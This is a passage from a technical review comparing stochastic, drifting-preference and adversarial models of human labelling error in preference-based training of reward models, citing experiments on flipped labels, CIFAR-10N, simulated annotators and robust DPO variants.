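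The result also depends on whether a tired person's choices count as errors. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) lets the true utility change arbitrarily from round to round. When the utility curves smoothly down from a single peak, the algorithm's regret against the best fixed option still grows only at about √T over T rounds. This guarantee holds even if fatigue returns every session, but only because tired choices count as real preferences in this model.

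### Feedback that fits the assumption

The assumption fits a single person who is still learning their own tastes. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) gives the example of people on TikTok or Yelp, who can't know in advance how much they will like everything on offer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may also refine their preferences while a model such as ChatGPT learns to write for them personally. The assumption could also fit a small, stable team that misreads its instructions at first and then corrects itself.

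Large projects fit less well because t counts the project's labels, not each person's. Suppose all annotators learn at the same rate, with a distortion of 1 on their first label and 1/√n on their nth. One person who gives 10,000 labels contributes a total distortion of about 200, while a hundred people who give 100 labels each contribute about 1,860. If the project grows by hiring more people who each give 100 labels, the total distortion grows in proportion to T, just as it does with recurring fatigue.

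Errors that experience doesn't correct, such as a lasting preference for fluent answers with subtle mistakes, don't fit at all.

### Several imperfect sources

A developer might try to avoid the problem by asking several people about each comparison. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, without assuming that errors shrink. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's attempt with a fixed reference model's. The sources can be annotators, experts or other AI models. Each source's choice probabilities can differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over all episodes.

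Leaving aside the complexity of the problem and the cost of learning how the environment works, their algorithm's regret is of the order of

√(K/M) + ω

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. With 10,000 episodes and choice probabilities that are off by 2 percentage points on average, ω is 200:

| Sources per comparison | Part due to randomness | Part due to imperfection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
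| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 210 |

Adding sources reduces only the part due to randomness, because all the sources might make the same mistake. In the proof, one of two actions really beats the reference 52% of the time and the other 50%, but every source picks at random, so no number of sources can reveal which action is better. This only requires people to miss a small difference, as in the formality example. If real annotators make opposite mistakes, averaging will cancel some of them, but the guarantee can't rely on that.

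Shi and colleagues therefore don't solve the problem of recurring fatigue. If tired annotators give a quarter of the labels and their probabilities are off by 8 points, the average error is again 2 points. Going from 10,000 episodes to a million raises ω from 200 to 20,000, but raises √K only from 100 to 1,000. Shi and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, regret can grow more slowly than K only if the average error tends towards zero.

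Allowing for imperfection still helps when the total error, ω, is small. A standard algorithm that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret of the order of ω√K over K episodes. With one source, 10,000 episodes and an ω of 10, that is 1,000, compared with 110 for the algorithm that Shi and colleagues propose. Like the algorithm for flipped labels, theirs gives less weight to more uncertain comparisons and needs an upper limit on ω in advance. They suggest √(K/M) as a default, where M is the number of sources. With 10,000 episodes, this allows an average error of 1 percentage point for one source, but only 0.1 points for each of 100 sources.

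## Which kind of model fits human error when they are compared?

Guarantees for corrupted feedback usually depend on how many labels are wrong. An experiment by Wu suggests that which labels are wrong matters just as much.

Wu trained versions of two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), on HH-RLHF. Each version trained on 160,800 comparisons, with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed at random. Wu then tested every version on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

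Reversed labels shrank the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Wu estimates that reversing 16.3% of the labels halves DeBERTa's margin and reversing 32.6% halves Gemma's.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably not notice the damage from reversed labels. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. It must have gone from right to wrong on about 6% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%, so most of the changes cancelled out.

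Wu then kept the share of reversed labels at 30% but chose them by reward margin. The table shows the effect on DeBERTa:

| Labels that Wu reversed | Test pairs that the model ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| The 30% of pairs with the largest margins | 23% |
| The 30% of pairs with the smallest margins | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the closest 30% of pairs did almost as much damage as reversing half of all labels at random. A noise model with a single flip rate would treat the first three rows the same.

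Wu constructed these errors and didn't observe them in people. Wu targeted close pairs because language models acting as judges more readily accepted a false account of their own choice when their preference was weak. Wu didn't show this link in the people who failed to notice that their choices had been swapped. The test is also harsher than ordinary indecision, because Wu reversed every label in the group, while people who guess on a close pair pick the worse response about half the time. Annotators would get every label wrong only if something consistently drew them to the worse response.

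### Where real mistakes fall

Image labelling offers better evidence of where people make mistakes, because each picture has a correct label. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created the CIFAR-10N dataset by paying crowdworkers to label the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories. Three people labelled each picture, and about 18% of their labels were wrong.

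Many noise models assume that the chance of each mistake depends only on the picture's category, so that every deer is equally likely to be mislabeled as a horse. To test this, Wei and colleagues divided each category into five groups of similar-looking pictures. They compared the human errors in each group with artificial errors that had the same average confusion rates between categories. The human errors varied between groups far more than the artificial ones did, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain (p < 10⁻³⁵).

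People also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. All three workers were right on 60% of pictures, compared with the 56% expected if they had erred independently. On about 240 pictures, all three gave the same wrong answer. A majority vote reduced the error rate to 9%, but it would have reduced it to 8% or less if the errors had been independent.

Human errors reduced networks' accuracy more than artificial errors did. Wei and colleagues built a set of labels by using a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. A standard network trained on this set was 9 percentage points less accurate than one trained on artificial errors with the same confusion rates. A method that corrects for the average confusion between categories, much as robust DPO corrects for an average flip rate, was still 7 points less accurate on the human errors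 than on the artificial ones.

This gap can shrink or even reverse. Divide-Mix, which first selects labels that are probably correct and then uses the remaining pictures more cautiously, was only 0.3 points worse on the human errors. Another method, ELR, was 1.6 points better on them. On a similar collection with 100 categories, the gap for a standard network was only 1.2 points.

Some of the "mistakes" in that larger collection were reasonable answers. For example, workers often chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, but the official label was "flatfish". With preference labels, mistakes are even harder to separate from legitimate disagreement.

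Errors in preference labels probably depend on the item too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. CIFAR-10N therefore supports models with item-specific flip rates over models with one rate for all items. It can't show whether errors are steady or drift, because Wei and colleagues compared mistakes across pictures, not over time.

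### Simulated annotators who never tire

Researchers usually test learning algorithms on simulated annotators, because real ones are slow and expensive and nobody knows their true rewards. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, provided a standard set of simulated annotators who compare short clips of simulated robots:

- Oracle always prefers the clip with the higher total reward.
- Stoc chooses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.
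- Mistake gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- Skip declines to answer if neither clip shows much good behaviour.
- Equal reports a tie if the two rewards are close.
- Myopic cares most about the end of a clip, and gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it.

Two leading algorithms learned well from Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake. Label smoothing didn't solve the problem. For a four-legged walking robot, the algorithms learned more from Skip and Equal than from Oracle, which always had to choose. Allowing annotators to report ties may therefore help even when they make no mistakes.

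All six annotators behave the same way on their thousandth comparison as on their first, because the standard set includes no fatigue, learning or change of preference. Fatigue would be easy to add by making Mistake's error rate rise from 5% to 20% during each session. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each annotator may not exactly match real behaviour and suggest combining them. Later researchers have adopted the standard set. *RIME* (2024), for example, uses several of its annotators to test a method for learning from noisy preferences. An algorithm can do well on such tests even if it copes badly with drift.

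### Treating bad labels as rare outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and a few are outliers. They give each label its own adjustment, δ:

P(the recorded choice) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

δ is zero for an ordinary label, but it can be large for a label that contradicts the rewards, so that the rewards don't have to change to fit that label. Training adds a penalty of λ times the size of each δ, which keeps most of them at zero.

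This limits how strongly any one label can pull on the rewards. In the usual fit, the strength of the pull is 1 minus the probability the model gave the recorded choice, so a label that contradicts a reward difference of 5 pulls with strength 0.99. If λ is 0.6, no label can pull with strength above 0.6.

In this method, most labels follow the usual formula, as in a noise model, but the outliers can be anywhere and somebody may have chosen them to mislead, as in an adversarial model.

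Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated rewards. With n labels, s outliers and k possible combinations of prompt and response, the bound is of the order of

(s + k) / n

The error disappears only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. With 1,000 combinations and 500 outliers, the bound falls from 0.15 for 10,000 labels to 0.0015 for a million. If outliers are always 5% of the labels, the bound never falls below 0.05. A steady error rate causes the same problem for a budget of flipped labels.

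The theorem supports the method less than it first appears to, because its penalty is so high that every adjustment stays at zero and the method becomes the usual fit. The theorem therefore shows that the usual fit can already tolerate a few outliers of limited size.

The experiments are a better test of the adjustments. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on three kinds of artificial error: random choices, a focus on the end of each clip, and mistakes on the clearest pairs. Their method beat the usual fit in 26 of 27 settings, although results varied a lot between runs. The table shows part of the results for a four-legged robot, where 1 means that it performed as well as a robot trained on the true reward:

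| Simulated errors | Usual fit | With adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices, moderate noise | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Random choices, high noise | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Wrong labels on the clearest 6% of pairs | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Wrong labels on the clearest 25% of pairs | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Wrong labels on the clearest quarter of pairs ruined training with either method. This seems to conflict with Wu's finding that errors on clear pairs did little more damage than random errors.

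A simple calculation supports Bukharin and colleagues. Suppose a reward model has only one feature, and pairs differ on it by amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1. The 30% of pairs with the largest differences contain 51% of the total difference, so reversing their labels cancels all the evidence. The 30% with the smallest differences contain only 9%, so reversing their labels removes 18% of the evidence. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to a reward model's learning, but did not test this explanation. A language model can learn much more complicated patterns than a model with one feature, so both results could be right for their own setting, but it is unclear which errors are worst for language models.

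### How many of the labels are bad?

Bukharin and colleagues also applied their method to real preference labels, training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF and on a set of human judgements about summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the model's responses to 800 test prompts from each dataset. The method's adjustments raised the model's win rate against its starting version from 60% to 64% for HH-RLHF and from 58% to 62% for summaries. These gains are modest, but Claude also disagreed more often with the labels that the method had adjusted, which suggests that the method found some real mistakes.

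The method adjusted 10.8% of the labels on summaries but only 1.2% in HH-RLHF. Other estimates for HH-RLHF are far higher. Wu infers an error rate of 10–15% from the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. The earlier calculation, for people with identical preferences, gave about 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* flags 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, compared with 3.6% in HelpSteer, another dataset of human judgements.

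These estimates differ so much partly because the methods define a bad label differently. An outlier method counts only labels that strongly contradict the learned rewards, while an estimate based on agreement also counts honest differences in taste. A developer therefore can't take a published error rate for HH-RLHF and use it in a correction formula based on a different definition.

### A defence that doesn't look for flips

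Yang and colleagues designed a version of DPO to withstand an opponent who can flip up to K labels. Their theory covers a simplified model that scores responses by fixed features. In this model, flipping a label changes each training step by a fixed amount, which depends only on how much the two responses differ in those features. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much harm each flip could do, without knowing which labels are wrong.

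Yang and colleagues' method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs whose labels could do the most harm. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. They prove a limit on how far the resulting model can be from one trained on clean labels, wherever the opponent places the flips. The limit accounts for both the error from throwing away good labels and the harm from flips that remain. It does not apply if there are more than K flips.

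They tested the method on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit comments, with 30% of the labels flipped in one of three ways. They describe this rate as a severe stress test, and all the flips were simulated. The table shows how far each method's model ended up from one trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so lower numbers are better:

| Method | Random flips | Flips on the most influential pairs | Flips coordinated to mislead |
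|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a pull towards the starting model | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO, the correction by Chowdhury and colleagues, was by far the best method when labels were flipped at random. But when the flips had a pattern, it did two to four times as badly as ordinary DPO, even with the right flip rate. Its formula assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, so it strengthens the misleading pattern instead of cancelling it.

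Trim-K worked well when it removed the right pairs, but it barely helped against random flips and was slightly worse than ordinary DPO against coordinated ones. The added pull helped against coordinated flips but did more harm than good against random ones.

Human errors may not match any of these columns. They aren't uniformly random, because they depend on the item, and ordinary annotators don't coordinate them to mislead a model. They may also be rarer on the most influential pairs, because large differences between two responses are often easy to see. If so, Trim-K would discard some of the most reliable labels.

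### Matching each effect to a model

Averaging does not remove errors that point the same way, as the reworded prompts showed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that such errors can occur even when annotators are independent. Correlated errors also make a large dataset less informative than it looks. If any two annotators' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 annotators is only about as precise as the average of 9 independent ones.

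The table compares each family of model with this and the earlier evidence. The entries are judgements about the usual versions of these models, not measurements.

| Effect | Stochastic noise model | Drifting-preference model | Adversarial feedback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Good fit: errors are steady and independent | Poor fit: nothing drifts, so discounting old labels wastes them | Poor fit: errors never stop, so they outgrow any fixed budget |
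| Fatigue | Partial fit: the error rate would have to rise during a session and recover after rest | Poor fit: the newest labels may be the worst | Poor fit: fatigue returns every session, and the model ignores its pattern |
| Inattentiveness | Good fit for random clicks, if each annotator has their own error rate; poor fit for always choosing the longer answer | Poor fit: there may be no trend | Partial fit: any habit is allowed, but only if it spoils few labels |
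| Changed preferences | Poor fit: the new preference counts as error | Good fit: rewards can change | Mixed fit: a flip budget treats the change as corruption, while arbitrary-preference models allow it but may not keep up |
| Shared bias | Poor fit: agreement counts as evidence of accuracy | Poor fit: a constant bias looks like a constant preference | Partial fit: shared errors are allowed, but a lasting bias exceeds the budget |

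No single family of models fits every effect well. Stochastic models fit the most effects, but only when they allow error rates to vary between people and items. The simplest version, which uses one flip rate for all labels, fits little besides random button-pressing.

Fatigue falls between the families of models because it changes over time but mainly affects reliability. The formula with two clocks could describe it better than any of the usual versions.

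Shared bias, such as the wording effect that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, is the hardest to model because labels alone may not reveal it. Detecting it takes outside information, such as labels collected under different instructions.

### Describing people and protecting the learner

A model of human error can protect a learner even if it describes people badly. For example, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, and this assumption limits the damage from a mistake whether or not the rate is accurate. An adversarial model describes a tired annotator poorly, but it is meant to protect against errors that nobody has anticipated.

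Whether Trim-K is worth using depends on how likely harmful flips are, because it also changes the model when the labels are clean. When Yang and colleagues applied Trim-K to clean labels but set it to expect 30% of them to be flipped, the resulting model was 0.018 away from the one trained by ordinary DPO. When the flips fell on the most influential pairs, ordinary DPO was 0.155 away, while Trim-K was again only 0.018 away. If these were the only two possibilities, Trim-K would do better on average whenever the chance of such flips was above about 12% (0.018/0.155). The softer version stays closer on clean labels (0.007) but ends up farther away under these flips (0.064).

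Protection against purely random error is often less urgent. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half of its labels replaced by random ones still scored 76% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 84% without added noise. With two possible answers, replacing half the labels at random reverses about a quarter of them. The cases where robust DPO made results worse suggest that developers should worry more about patterned errors, even if they are less common.

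An accurate description of human error doesn't guarantee protection against it either. A developer might correctly believe that annotators share a bias towards fluent answers, but be unable to remove it without knowing its size. A developer might also know the exact share of wrong labels but not which labels are wrong, as was the case when robust DPO failed.

In practice, a developer could use different models to describe annotators and to test the reward model. To describe annotators, the developer could fit a noise model with separate error rates for annotators and items, and let those rates change over time if repeated pairs show that they do. The developer could then test the trained reward model against several patterns of artificial error to see what happens if the noise model is wrong.

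### The missing comparison

None of the works cited here compares all three families on time-stamped labels from real people. Wei and colleagues didn't look at time, Jung and colleagues assumed the right answers stayed fixed, and Son and colleagues simulated the changes in preference.

Researchers could compare noise models with drifting-preference models by fitting both to the first part of a labelling project and seeing which better predicts the later labels. Some of the test labels should come from the same annotators after a rest, and some of the pairs should be repeats from earlier sessions, so that a model can't score well just by learning the shortcuts annotators take when tired.

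Researchers can't measure how well an adversarial model fits human error, because it doesn't predict which labels will be wrong. To compare it with other models, they would instead have to train a language model with each method and ask rested annotators to judge the responses. The public datasets described earlier lack the information for either test.
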